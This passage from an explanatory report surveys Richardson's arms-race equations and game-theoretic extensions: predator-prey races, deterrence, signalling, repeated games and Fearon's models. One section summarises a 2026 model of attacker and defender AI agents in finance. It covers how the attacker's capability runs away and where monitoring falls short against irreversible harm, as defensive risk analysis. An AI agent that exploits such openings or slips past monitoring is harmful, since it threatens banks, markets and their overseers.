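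This mechanism also suggests why the two sides may react unequally. Dawkins and Krebs call their explanation the life-dinner principle, because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. In a passage quoted in Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle*, they argue that a mutation that makes foxes lose races may survive longer than one that makes rabbits lose them. Selection therefore acts more strongly on rabbits, which in Richardson's terms have the larger reaction coefficient. Smith sees a military parallel in Vietnam, where the weaker side won because it had more at stake.

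In *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024) tested this reasoning with a mathematical model and found that it often fails. Losing a chase is worse for the rabbit than for the fox, but the strength of selection also depends on how often each animal is in one. Most prey outnumber their predators, so a fox hunts constantly while a given rabbit may rarely meet a fox. Dawkins himself had called this the rare-enemy principle.

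Suppose a fox attacks 100 times a year and half its attacks succeed. Foxes and rabbits each die from causes unrelated to the chase at a rate of 0.5 per year. Foxes also starve at a rate of 0.2 per year, which rises if they catch less. The table uses the model by McLean and colleagues to show how much longer an animal can expect to live if its chance of winning each chase improves by one percentage point.

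| Rabbits per fox | Gain in a rabbit's expected life | Gain in a fox's expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Selection is stronger on rabbits when there are 100 rabbits per fox, as the life-dinner principle predicts, but three times stronger on foxes when there are 1,000. If rabbits were killed only by foxes, and foxes only by hunger, selection would be equally strong on both, however quickly a hungry fox starved. In a second model, where running speeds evolve, either species can end up ahead, and the share of successful attacks often settles at an intermediate value.

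Richardson's equations take k and l as given, so they can't explain why one side reacts more strongly than the other. The biological models attribute the difference to what each side stands to lose and how often the two meet. The same factors may matter in human conflicts. For example, a small country faces its one powerful enemy every day, while that enemy has many other concerns.

Dawkins and Krebs also consider how races can turn out. One lineage may drive the other extinct, or reach an optimum that prevents the other from reaching its own. Both may reach an optimum together, as flowers and bees may have done. The race may also cycle without end, which a Richardson race between two sides does not do. Dawkins and Krebs think that symmetric races between species are unlikely to matter much, because competitors tend to diverge instead of escalating. Two neighbouring powers that fear each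 other's armies are less able to diverge.

### AI agents that attack and defend

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) studies the risks to banks and markets from AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions themselves, such as making payments or placing trades. Nagaraj and Lee model a race between attackers and defenders who both use AI agents, and they name Richardson's equations as the model's direct predecessor.

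The model has two main levels. The first, x, is the attacker's capability. The second, y, is the defender's stock of prevention, meaning how many dangerous openings the defender has removed or hardened, for example by withdrawing an agent's permission to make large payments. In the notation used here:

dx/dt = x(μe^(−θy) − δ)

dy/dt = r − ξx

Without prevention, the attacker's capability grows at the rate μ and decays at the rate δ. Prevention reduces the growth because a capability is less worth building when there is less to attack, and θ measures the strength of this effect. The defender adds to prevention at a constant rate r, and each unit of the attacker's capability creates new openings at the rate ξ.

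Nagaraj and Lee illustrate the model with μ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, θ = 1, r = 0.3 and ξ = 0.5. The attacker's capability and the defender's prevention stay constant at 0.6 and 1.61, but this equilibrium is unstable. A curve through it, called a separatrix, divides the starting points that lead to containment from those that lead to runaway. The defender needs a starting stock of prevention of about 0.7 to contain an attacker with a capability of 0.3, and about 2.8 if the capability is 1.0. Above the curve, the attacker's capability dies away, but below it the attacker opens new weaknesses faster than the defender closes them, until no prevention is left and the risk of irreversible harm grows without limit.

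Two strongly reacting powers with goodwill face a similar boundary in Richardson's model, but there more arms on either side bring a runaway closer. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, more prevention makes a runaway less likely, because each side's level holds the other's down instead of raising it. Close to the equilibrium, the distances from it follow Lanchester's equations exactly, so the model is more like one of a battle than one of an arms race. Nagaraj and Lee call it a "Lanchester/Lotka-Volterra-type" system; the Lotka-Volterra equations describe predators and prey. The defender also doesn't react to the attacker in Richardson's sense, since r stays the same however dangerous the attacker becomes.

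Monitoring has no effect on this boundary. Nagaraj and Lee treat it as a separate cost, needed to limit reversible harm, and assume that it must keep pace with the attacker's capability. In their example, which discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year, monitoring costs a total of 5 units if capability stays constant and 50 if it grows by 9 per cent a year. Completely removing a dangerous permission costs 2 units in either case. They acknowledge that these measures prevent different kinds of harm, so the figures don't show that one is better value than the other.

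They conclude that only prevention can reduce the risk of irreversible harm across the financial system. This follows largely from their assumptions, because their equation for that risk has no term for monitoring. They justify leaving it out by assuming that review can't stop an irreversible action in time. The assumption is reasonable for a payment that settles in milliseconds, but less so for an attack that takes weeks to prepare, which a monitor might notice early.

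The simulations show that the algebra is right, but they aren't evidence about real attackers or banks because all the parameter values are assumed. Nagaraj and Lee call calibration the central open problem. They single out the growth rate of attackers' capability, which determines which side of each threshold the system is on. They suggest that tests of leading AI models' hacking abilities could eventually be used to estimate it. Such tests wouldn't be enough to locate the separatrix, which also depends on how fast defenders remove openings and how fast attackers create new ones.

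## Deriving the reaction terms from the agents' own choices

Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that in Richardson's models "states react automatically" and make no decisions. But a government that weighs its options carefully can still follow a linear rule. Economists and control engineers have derived such rules from what governments want, what arms cost them and what they know about each other. These derivations explain what k, a and g mean and give a reason to expect them to change.

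### Cost against shortfall

Suppose A's government has a target T for its arms that rises with B's level, so that T = ry + s. Here r is the number of pounds' worth of arms A wants for each pound's worth B has, and s is what it would want if B had none. Arms are expensive, so A may stop short of the target. Let it choose the x that minimises:

½cx² + ½p(T − x)²

The first term is the burden of A's arms and the second is a penalty for falling short. Because both are squares, each further pound of spending or shortfall hurts more than the last. A stops where the burden of one more pound equals the penalty it avoids, which is where cx = p(T − x). Solving for x gives A's best response:

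x = θ(ry + s), with θ = p/(c + p)

So A buys a fixed share θ of its target. If the penalty weighs four times as much as the burden, θ is 0.8. With r = 0.75 and s = £25 million, the best response is x = 0.6y + 20, which is the mild power's line from the earlier sections.

If the government moves gradually towards this best response, at the rate a, then:

dx/dt = a[θ(ry + s) − x]

This is Richardson's equation with k = aθr and g = aθs. Setting a to 0.5 gives the mild power's other constants, 0.3 and 10. The slope of A's best response is θr, or k/a, and B's is l/b, so the stability condition is that the product of the two slopes is less than 1.

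The cost of arms can therefore stop a race that would continue if both governments bought all they wanted. If each wants a 20 per cent lead but buys only four-fifths of its target, both slopes are 0.96 and the race stops. With s still at £25 million, it stops at £500 million each, which leaves each government £125 million short of its target.

In this derivation the burden c lowers k and g, while a measures only the speed of adjustment. Richardson put the burden into a. His version follows if a government changes its arms in proportion to what it would gain from the change:

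dx/dt = η[p(T − x) − cx]

The fatigue coefficient is now η(c + p) and the reaction coefficient is ηpr. If c doubles for both mild powers, k falls from 0.3 to 0.25 in the first derivation, whereas in the second k stays the same and a rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Under both derivations, the two powers settle at £33 million each, but they approach that level at different speeds.

### What a side needs to deter or to attack

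The target also needs an explanation. In *Some simple models of arms races* (1964), Intriligator drew a reaction curve for each side, showing its best stock of weapons given the opponent's. He drew these curves for Richardson's model and for one in which each side aims for a fixed ratio. In *Strategic Considerations in the Richardson Model of Arms Races* (1975), he derived the curves from what a nuclear power needs in order to deter or to attack.

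A simplified derivation uses the missile war equations in Brito and Intriligator (1974), *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*. Let f be the number of enemy missiles that one attacking missile destroys. If B fires all y of its missiles at A's x missiles, A has x − fy left to fire at B's cities. If A believes that 200 surviving missiles would deter B, it wants x = fy + 200. If f is 0.5 and B has the same goal, each side settles at 400 missiles. The slope of the reaction curve is f, which depends on accuracy, silos and warheads rather than on either side's mood. Missiles that carry several warheads can push f above 1, and then no pair of stocks lets both sides deter.

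If B instead wants to be able to attack, and would risk it if A were left with no more than 50 missiles, it needs x − fy to be at most 50. B must therefore have at least (x − 50)/f missiles. If A has 400 missiles, B needs 400 to deter an attack but 700 to launch one. The slope for attack is 1/f, so if both powers want to be able to attack, each has a slope of 2 and the result is a runaway arms race.

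If A wants to deter and B wants to be able to attack, the slopes are f and 1/f, so their product is 1 however accurate the missiles are. A wants at least 200 of its missiles to survive an attack, and B wants at most 50 of them to survive, so no pair of stockpiles satisfies both. Both stockpiles therefore grow forever, though at a steady rate.

In the 1974 paper, Brito and Intriligator added the time missiles spend in flight and uncertainty about which silos are already empty. A warhead that hits an empty silo destroys nothing, so firing at missiles becomes less useful as the war goes on. An attacker that targets both missiles and cities fires at missiles first, then switches to cities and does not switch back. In this model, military planners work out the value of a war for each combination of the two sides' missile stocks, and politicians use these values when they divide national income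 between arms and consumption.

These curves are only as reliable as their thresholds. *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986) criticises Intriligator and Brito's later claim that some arms races lead to peace, because it depends on questionable assumptions about when a government would attack or be deterred. Nobody knows whether deterring a given government would take 200 surviving missiles or only 20. The curves also need not be straight. Brubaker (1973), in *Economic Models of Arms Races*, examined breaks in the relation between the weapons that survive an attack on each side, and changed the curves to allow for governments that also value civilian wealth.

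### When one side plans and the other reacts

In the quadratic example, A treats B's level as fixed, although B will respond to whatever A does. Suppose instead that A knows B always settles at y = 0.6x + 20 and takes this into account when choosing its own level. A's best choice is then about £40 million, which brings B to £44 million. Each would otherwise have spent £50 million. The sum of A's burden and penalty falls by about 7 per cent.

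A would find it hard to stick to this choice. Once B is at £44 million, A's best response is £46 million, so A is tempted to add £6 million. *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games* (Cruz, 1975) describes the general problem, in which a leader who announces a strategy first, knowing how the follower will respond, usually wants to revise it partway through.

Optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal, can be used to find the best path for one side when the other follows a known rule. In *An Optimal Control Model of Arms Races* (1977), Gillespie, Zinnes and colleagues combined Richardson's equation with a goal of "arms balance" taken from writing on the balance of power. They estimated the model for the United States and the Soviet Union from 1947 to 1972, and for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and Israel and its Arab neighbours, from 1950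 to 1972. The superpowers' strategies were unstable in the analysis of the two countries alone, but stable in the analysis of their alliances. Israel's policy led to a stable equilibrium, but the Arab states' policy did not.

The superpowers paid for most of their alliances' arms, so such a sharp reversal may reflect the choice of budget series more than policy. The method also takes the goal as given and tests only how well it fits. And it lets only one side plan at a time, so the estimate of each superpower's policy treats the other as an automaton.

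### Plans and rules

A differential game lets both sides plan. Each chooses its spending over time to serve its own aims, and the weapons stocks change accordingly. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by departing alone, but the result depends on what the sides can see. Cruz distinguishes two main cases:

- **Open-loop.** Each side commits itself at the start to a complete schedule of spending and never looks at the stocks again.
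- **Closed-loop.** Each side commits itself to a rule that turns the current stocks into current spending. If it reworks the problem at a later date, it arrives at the same rule.

Brito's 1972 model was the first step from Richardson's equations to a game of this kind. Each country divides its income between consumption and weapons and maximises the value of consumption and defence over all future years, with later years counting for less. Brito and Intriligator report that an equilibrium exists if each additional weapon improves a country's defence by less than the one before and similar conditions hold for the enemy's weapons. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1987), in *Perfect equilibrium in a model of competitive arms accumulation*, class the model as open-loop, while *軍縮の微分ゲームモデル* ("A differential game model of disarmament") classes it as closed-loop.

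Simaan and Cruz (1975), *Formulation of Richardson's Model of Arms Race from a Differential Game Viewpoint*, made the link to Richardson exact. In their model, two nations choose closed-loop strategies to minimize costs that are quadratic in arms, spending and consumption. Marginal costs are therefore linear, so each nation's best rule makes its spending a linear function of the two nations' arms stocks. Substituting these rules into the equations for the stocks gives equations of Richardson's form.

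A companion paper by the same two engineers, *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control*, does this for decisions made in stages and proposes deriving Richardson's coefficients from the game. An analyst would predict k from each side's aims and costs, whereas earlier researchers had estimated it from budgets. Moriarty (1984), in *Differential Game Theory Applied to a Model of the Arms Race*, extended the approach to three nations and compared five ways of solving the game, two of which allow coalitions.

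### Why watching the rival can reduce arms

The choice between a plan and a rule affects how much the two sides arm. van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw compared both with cooperation, in a model of a Western market economy and an Eastern planned one. In the model, taxes to fund weapons reduce households' consumption and leisure, and security depends on the difference between the two sides' weapon stocks. The two economies have the same tastes and technology and end up with the same equations.

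In this report's notation, each government buys weapons at the rate i, and its stock wears out at the rate δ, so dx/dt = i − δx. Each wants a lead of m and minimises the total over time of:

½ci² + ½p(m − x + y)²

It discounts future costs at the rate ρ. In both types of equilibrium, A's purchases follow the same kind of equation:

i = g + k(y − x)

The constants differ:

| | Reaction coefficient k solves | Grievance g |
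|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 2k² + (ρ + 2δ)k = p/c | (p/c)m/(ρ + δ) |
| Closed-loop | 3k² + (ρ + 2δ)k = p/c | (p/c)m/(ρ + δ + k) |

With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, wear of 10 per cent, p/c = 0.02 and a desired lead of £75 million, each side's stock settles at £100 million under open-loop plans and £75 million under closed-loop rules. If the two governments cooperate and weigh both sides' welfare equally, they buy nothing and let their weapons wear out, because whatever makes one side safer makes the other less safe by the same amount.

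The extra k in the closed-loop formula for g explains the difference. A government that buys a weapon gains a lead, which loses value through wear and discounting. If the rival can see the weapon, it also buys more and erodes the lead further, so the purchase is worth less and both sides buy less. In the published version, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1990) add that welfare is also higher, and they conclude that countries should be encouraged to monitor each other's weapons.

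That advice depends on how the rival responds. If B gave way on seeing A's weapons, A would have another reason to buy them, and monitoring could increase A's arms. Monitoring also makes no difference in the model if each extra pound of a country's lead over its rival is always worth the same, because k is then zero.

Since A responds only to the gap, the game provides a foundation for Richardson's rivalry variant, with wear in place of fatigue. Richardson had rejected that variant because it can't produce a runaway arms race. If ambition, m, is zero, both sides want only parity, and both stocks wear away to nothing even without a treaty.

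Open-loop budgets fit Richardson's equations as well as closed-loop ones do, although under open-loop plans neither side sees the other's weapons. Each side works out in advance how the initial gap will close, and the resulting schedule looks like a series of reactions. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw therefore consider it misleading to call the coefficients in the open-loop case reactions. The two cases would look different only after a surprise. If B unexpectedly acquired another £10 million of arms, A would raise its purchases by £0.5 million per year under a closed-loop plan but would keep to its original schedule under an open-loop one.

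### Forecasting each other

Brito and Intriligator found that planning ahead could threaten stability. In their model, no country can hold more weapons than its whole national income could maintain. This limit and diminishing returns to weapons together guarantee that the reaction curves meet. They proved that the equilibrium is stable if both countries are short-sighted, each optimising as if the other's stock will stay constant. If each country instead predicts the other's future stock from its current level and rate of change, and plans its own arms accordingly, Brito and Intriligator say only that stability is in question.

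Forecasting can destabilise the mild powers. If they set their budgets once a year and respond to each other's current budgets, the gap between them shrinks by four-fifths every year. If each instead responds to where its rival would be in three years if last year's change continued, the lead changes hands every year and the gap eventually grows by about 36 per cent a year. When B adds £1 million, A prepares for £3 million more, and B then extrapolates A's response in the same way. For this pair, the gap still closes if they look less than two years ahead.

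The forecasts are at fault because they assume that the rival's latest change will continue at the same rate. In the closed-loop game, each side foresees the other's behaviour correctly and the stocks settle, but this foresight requires each government to know the other's aims and costs. Governments that lack this knowledge may well extrapolate from the rival's latest change instead.

### What happens to k when policy changes

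If Richardson's coefficients come from choices, they change when the reasons for those choices change. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. In the table, one feature of the closed-loop example changes at a time, for both sides together.

| Change | k | a | g (£ million per year) | Each stock settles at (£ million) |
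|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.150 | 7.5 | 75 |
| Neither side can see the other's weapons | 0.055 | 0.155 | 10.0 | 100 |
| Each side wants half the lead | 0.050 | 0.150 | 3.8 | 38 |
| Buying weapons is twice as burdensome | 0.030 | 0.130 | 4.2 | 42 |
| Weapons last twice as long | 0.060 | 0.110 | 9.4 | 187 |
| The discount rate is 15 per cent | 0.042 | 0.142 | 5.1 | 51 |

Only the change in the desired lead has the effect Richardson would have expected, since it alters the grievance g and leaves the other constants unchanged. An analyst who had fitted k and a to past budgets could use them to predict the effect of settling a dispute, if the analyst also knew how much the settlement would reduce g.

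The other changes are harder to predict from past budgets. In the model, costlier weapons lower both k and a, because a combines wear with a side's reaction to its own lead, and a government with costlier weapons reacts less to both stocks. An analyst might instead raise a to represent greater fatigue and keep k at 0.05. Longer-lasting weapons raise k, lower a and more than double the stocks without either side becoming more hostile.

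Foreign aid is another example. *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control* suggests that the game could help assess aid from a large nation to smaller ones in an arms race. In the quadratic example, aid that halves the burden of arms for both mild powers raises their best-response slopes from 0.6 to 0.67 and their equilibrium from £50 million to £67 million. A forecast that kept the old coefficients and treated the aid as a gift of weapons would miss this rise, because the weapons would wear out and the equilibrium would stay at £50 million.

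Even after the coefficients are derived, a government's aims can't be inferred from its budgets alone. A mild power's k of 0.3 may belong to a government that wants three-quarters of its rival's level and buys 80 per cent of its target, or to one that wants equality and buys 60 per cent. Their past budgets would look the same, but if the burden of arms doubled, k would fall to 0.25 for the first and 0.21 for the second. Choosing between these forecasts requires evidence from outside the budgets, such as military plans or an earlier change in costs.

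### Choosing a budget when the rival's arms are uncertain

Governments also have to choose without full knowledge of the rival. *Forecasting Defense Spending of Conflicting Parties under Uncertainty* (Nakonechnyi, Kapustian and Shakotko, 2026) applies the yearly form of Richardson's equations to a country that knows its rival's arms and investment only within some range. The country looks for the strategy that keeps its own arms level close to a desired value over the widest possible range of rival behaviour. It may fix its investments in advance (an open-loop strategy) or make them depend on current levels (a closed-loop strategy).

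They apply the method to Ukraine and Russia, whose planned defence budgets for 2026 were $95.5 billion and $217 billion. They assume that each extra $1 billion of Russian spending adds $0.1 billion to Ukraine's budget the next year, and that each extra $1 billion of Ukrainian spending adds $0.6 billion to Russia's. The fatigue coefficients are only 0.08 for Ukraine and 0.01 for Russia. Without new Ukrainian investment, the equations give 2028 budgets of $127.5 billion for Ukraine and $325 billion for Russia.

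Suppose Ukraine wants to spend $130 billion in 2028, give or take $1 billion. It first adds about $2.5 billion of investment to bring the central forecast to $130 billion. Each $1 billion that Russia spends above or below its 2026 plan then moves Ukraine's 2028 budget by about $0.19 billion. Ukraine stays within its limits as long as Russia's 2026 spending is within $5.3 billion of the plan. If Ukraine invests a different amount, the central forecast is off target, and a smaller departure from Russia's plan can push the budget outside its limits.

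Nakonechnyi and colleagues justify this caution by saying that Nash strategies are ineffective when countries don't keep agreements. That is a weak reason, because a Nash equilibrium doesn't rely on agreements, and Cruz recommends it for situations in which nobody can guarantee cooperation. A better reason is that Ukraine would need to know Russia's aims and costs to calculate the equilibrium, but needs only a range for Russia's arms to calculate the cautious strategy.

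The guarantee covers uncertainty about Russia's level but not about the coefficients, which the method treats as known. The assumed values have kl far above ab, so both budgets would eventually grow at about 20 per cent a year. These values reproduce Ukraine's planned 2026 budget to within $1 billion, but starting from the 2022 figures they give $47 billion for 2023, when Ukraine spent $65 billion. Nakonechnyi and colleagues also left out all data from before 2022. Spending rose so sharply that year that including the earlier figures made the forecasts much worse. Russia's full-scale invasion had changed what both governments wanted from their armies, and coefficients fitted to earlier years were of little use afterwards.

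## Strategic behaviour that fixed reactions miss

An analyst can allow for a change of aims, such as the one in 2022, by re-estimating Richardson's coefficients. But even when their aims stay the same, some governments respond in ways that no fixed coefficients describe. They may arm less because a rival has armed more, arm against weapons that don't exist yet, hold back for fear of retaliation, or attack.

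### When more arms bring less response

In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two accounts of what a buildup does, which Arlt (2018) summarises in *Arms Races and the Onset of War*. In the spiral model, both states want only security, but neither can be sure of the other's intentions, so each treats the other's weapons as a threat and arms in reply. In the deterrence model, one state wants to overturn the status quo and will press its claims if the other looks weak, so a buildup by the defending state deters the challenger.

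The two models lead to opposite advice. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) recall in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that some Cold War analysts wanted the United States to reassure the Soviet Union so that it would not misread American motives, while others wanted toughness. Richardson's equations contain only the spiral. If k is positive, one side's disarmament always leads its rival to cut back too. A negative k would reverse this, but one government may respond in both ways to the same rival at different levels of arms.

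In *Arms Races and Arms Control*, Kydd (2000) developed a model in the spirit of deterrence theory. Arlt goes through it step by step. Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide in any proportion. A proposes a division, and B accepts or refuses. A and then B spend part of their income on arms, A makes a second offer, and finally each decides whether to attack. Spending on arms leaves less for consumption, but it improves a state's chances in a war and therefore the deal it can get without one.

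B can respond to A's arms by spending little and making concessions, spending just enough that A gains nothing by demanding more, or spending so much that it can make demands itself. The table uses a simplified version with invented numbers. Each side holds half of a stake worth £100 million. A war would cost each side £10 million, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms.

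| A's arms (£ million) | B's best response (£ million) | B's share of the stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 70% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 50% |
| 60 | 40 | 50% |
| 80 | 0 | None |

When A has only £4 million of arms, B can cheaply become strong enough to demand a larger share. At £10 million doing so no longer pays, so B cuts its arms to the minimum that deters A. B then keeps two-thirds of A's level until A reaches £75 million. At that level, deterring A costs B £50 million, the full value of its half of the stake, so B gives up if A arms any further.

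A straight line through the two middle rows fits them exactly, but predicts £2.7 million for B in the top row and £53 million in the bottom one. Richardson's submissiveness term lets a side give way, but only according to how far behind it is, whereas B here also considers what it would lose. If the stake and the cost of war were both twice as large, B would keep deterring A until A had £150 million.

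In Kydd's model, two states that know each other's incomes don't have an arms race. They can foresee how a buildup would end, so they agree at the start on how to divide what is in dispute, and each arms only enough to protect its share. A race requires doubt about who can afford it. Suppose B doesn't know whether A is rich or poor. A demands a larger share either way, but is bluffing if it is poor. A sceptical B refuses. A rich A then arms heavily enough to force a revision, while a poor A arms only enough to keep what it has. B learns A's income from the spending, and the second round of bargaining settles the dispute. A trusting B gives in at once, so there is no race, though A may have been bluffing.

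Good evidence of A's income would therefore prevent the race. In Richardson's equations such evidence would have no effect, because each side reacts to the other's arms regardless of what it knows about the other's finances.

War never breaks out in Kydd's model, even when B is unsure of A's strength. Arlt attributes this to the model's assumptions that the stake is divisible, that both states dislike risk, and that the buildup reveals A's strength before anyone can attack. In Kydd's earlier model, from 1997, each state is instead unsure of the other's motives, and striking first brings an advantage. If two states want only security but each fears that the other is greedy, both build up their arms. Each takes the other's buildup as confirmation of its fear, and both attack.

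### A small chance of a hostile rival

Baliga and Sjöström show that doubts about motives can start a race even when hostile governments are very rare. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. This cost may be political or moral as well as financial.

Suppose each government's cost of building the weapon is equally likely to be anything from zero to £80 million. Being without the weapon when the rival has it costs £100 million, and being the only one to have it brings a gain of £1 million. A government that knew its rival would not build would build only if its own cost were below £1 million. Only 1.25 per cent of governments are hostile in this sense, and for the rest the best outcome is that nobody builds.

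A 1.25 per cent risk of losing £100 million is enough to make a government build if building costs it less than about £2.2 million. That brings the share of governments that build to 2.8 per cent, and the greater risk persuades those with costs up to £3.8 million to build too. The share rises to 4.7 per cent, then 7.1, then 10, and after fourteen rounds of this reasoning every government builds. In practice, a government that understands the situation builds straight away, without going through the rounds.

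Let F(c) be the proportion of governments with a cost below c, and d the loss from being the only one without the weapon. Baliga and Sjöström prove that both sides are certain to build, however few hostile governments there are, if for every possible cost c:

F(c) × d ≥ c

The left side is the loss that a government with cost c should expect if it doesn't build and every government with a lower cost does. In the example this loss is 1.25c, which is more than c, so building is always the safer choice.

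The chain breaks if there is a large enough gap in the range of costs. If 1.25 per cent of governments had costs below £1 million and all the rest had costs above £40 million, the high-cost governments could hold back, because the small risk of facing a low-cost one would not justify building. In the original example, restraint also becomes possible if everyone knows that B's cost is above £2.2 million, even if A's cost stays secret.

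Richardson's equations wrongly predict that there will be no arms race in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Both sides start with no new weapons, so neither has anything to react to. Nearly every government also feels what Richardson would call goodwill, so g and h are negative and both sides stay at zero. The race in the model comes entirely from what each side expects the other to do.

Talking can prevent it, although words bind nobody. This is surprising, because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström let each side announce that it is a "dove" or a "hawk" before deciding, and found an equilibrium in which the announcements are informative. With the numbers above, it looks like this:

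| Cost of building (£ million) | Share of governments | Announcement | Builds the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12 | 15% | Dove | Always |
| 12 to 17 | 7% | Hawk | Unless the rival also says "hawk" |
| Above 17 | 78% | Dove | Only if the rival says "hawk" |

The middle group cares most about doing the same as its rival. A government in this group that calls itself a hawk provokes any dove into building, but it then knows what its rival will do, so it is never caught without the weapon. When two hawks meet, each learns that the other is not among the most hostile, and neither builds. Because the middle group call themselves hawks, there is a gap in the range of costs among the doves, and this gap breaks the chain.

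When the two sides can talk, neither builds in 62 per cent of cases, compared with none when they can't. In another 23 per cent, a false dove builds and leaves a sincere one behind. More pairs refrain as the gain from being ahead shrinks, with 85 per cent refraining when it is £0.1 million. However, the model also has an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages and build, and it doesn't guarantee that governments will avoid this outcome. Talk is useless if each side would rather build or strike whatever the other does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

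Baliga and Sjöström offer Hitler as an example of the false dove. In 1935 he signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, with no intention of respecting it. Their example of the hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the strategies but don't test the theory, since almost any negotiation would fit one of the three rows.

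Baliga and Sjöström later extended the model to conflicts in which a moderate government backs down if it expects its rival to be tough. Whether a government escalates or backs down in response to a rival therefore depends on the kind of conflict, whereas Richardson fixed the sign of the reaction in advance. Baliga and Sjöström also added an extremist third party that tries to manipulate the two sides.

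### Restraint under threat of retaliation

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both governments arm. If they face the same choice every year, the threat of retaliation can hold them back. Suppose each government gets 3 points in a year when neither arms and 1 point when both do. If only one arms, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each government refrains as long as the other has always refrained, but arms for ever after a single violation. Let δ be the discount factor, the present value of a point received next year. Keeping to the arrangement is then worth 3/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint pays if:

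δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A government will not cheat if δ, the value it places on next year's points relative to this year's, is more than one-half. If a violation takes two years to detect, the cheat collects 5 points twice, and δ must be at least 0.71 to deter it. Good monitoring therefore makes restraint easier to sustain. Tit-for-tat, in which each side copies the other's last move, is a milder threat because a cheat can restore good relations by accepting one bad year. It deters cheating only if δ is at least two-thirds.

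In this game each government is tempted to arm whether or not its rival has weapons. In Richardson's terms that is a positive grievance, and his equations predict that two disarmed powers with positive grievances begin to rearm at once. In the repeated game they can stay disarmed for ever. Their budgets would also give a misleading estimate of k, because neither side ever cheats and so neither ever reacts, even though a single violation would set off permanent arming on both sides.

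Fearon objects that this kind of restraint depends on the victim surviving to retaliate. Weapons accumulate, and a state that arms alone may use them. Suppose a government that arms alone gets 5 points that year, conquers its rival before the year ends, and gets 4 points every year afterwards. Restraint brings only 3 points a year, so cheating is better at any discount factor. On this view, arms control cannot hold both sides below the level of arms needed to deter an attack.

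### Choosing when to attack

In Fearon's model, each of two states either builds one unit of arms or doesn't, sees what the other has done, and then decides whether to attack. Units last forever and cost nothing to keep. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many units as the defender, and loses otherwise. Two patient states that value conquest build at the same pace until neither could win by building one more unit while the other built nothing. They stop when each state's number of units is the first whole number above 1/(m − 1).

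| Advantage an attacker needs (m) | Units at which each side stops |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 |

In Fearon's model, upkeep is free and each new unit costs the same as the last, so nothing corresponds to fatigue in Richardson's equations. Under those equations, any mutual reaction without fatigue grows without limit, but Fearon's states stop arming because further weapons would serve no purpose.

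How B responds to a given level of arms in A also depends on whether B can still save itself. Suppose an attacker needs an advantage of 1.5 to 1, A has five units, and both states are patient. If B has four, A can't win yet but could with one more, so B almost certainly builds. If B has three, A can already win unless B catches up. A almost certainly builds again to stay ahead, so B probably doesn't build. If B has two, its position is hopeless, neither side builds, and A attacks. In Richardson's equations, B would arm fastest when it had two, because its own fatigue would then be lowest.

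In a fuller version, the outcome of a war is uncertain and each side's chance of winning depends on the balance of arms. In one of Fearon's examples, scaled up here, each state has £100 million a year and a unit of arms costs £50 million. The winner of a war gets the equivalent of £180 million a year from then on, the loser gets nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms, the race stops at three units each. Averaged over all future years, with later years counting for less, racing to that point is worth £86.5 million a year to each state. Building once and then fighting at even odds is worth £86 million a year, so both states narrowly prefer to race.

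If the odds of winning follow the square of the force ratio, a lead in arms counts for more, and the race would stop only at six units each. Getting there would leave each state with £76.6 million a year, so both would rather fight at once. War then breaks out at the lowest level of arms, because both sides expect a long and expensive race. Richardson instead saw the danger at high levels of arms, where the situation can no longer last.

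Fearon also considers a greedy state facing one that wants only security. The greedy state has no reason to build weapons if its neighbour is certain to match them, and the neighbour has no reason to build them if the greedy state won't. So neither can be predictable, and the result depends partly on chance. In his first numerical example, the peaceful state ends up with one unit of arms and the greedy state with none in 98.6 per cent of cases. An analyst using Richardson's equations might well conclude from these arsenals that the peaceful state had the greater grievance.

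Higher maintenance costs can also lead states to hold more weapons, whereas in Richardson's equations a heavier burden always means fewer. In the example that stops at three units, suppose each unit costs £1 million a year to maintain. Peace is then worth less to both states, so attacking becomes more attractive, and each needs four units to deter the other. At £2 million, no level of arms is both high enough to deter an attack and cheap enough to sustain.

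*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) centres on a similar feedback. In its model, arms also help a state get its way on disputed issues, so two states compete in arms even when neither expects a war. They can cooperate by limiting this competition, but only down to the level of arms below which one of them would do better to attack. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint. Conditional restraint is therefore possible again, but it can save only the cost of arming for influence, not the cost of deterrence. Deterrence is expensive because a state that arms to deter has less reason to value the status quo, which forces its rival to arm more. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) extends the analysis to states that give more weight to the present than to the future.

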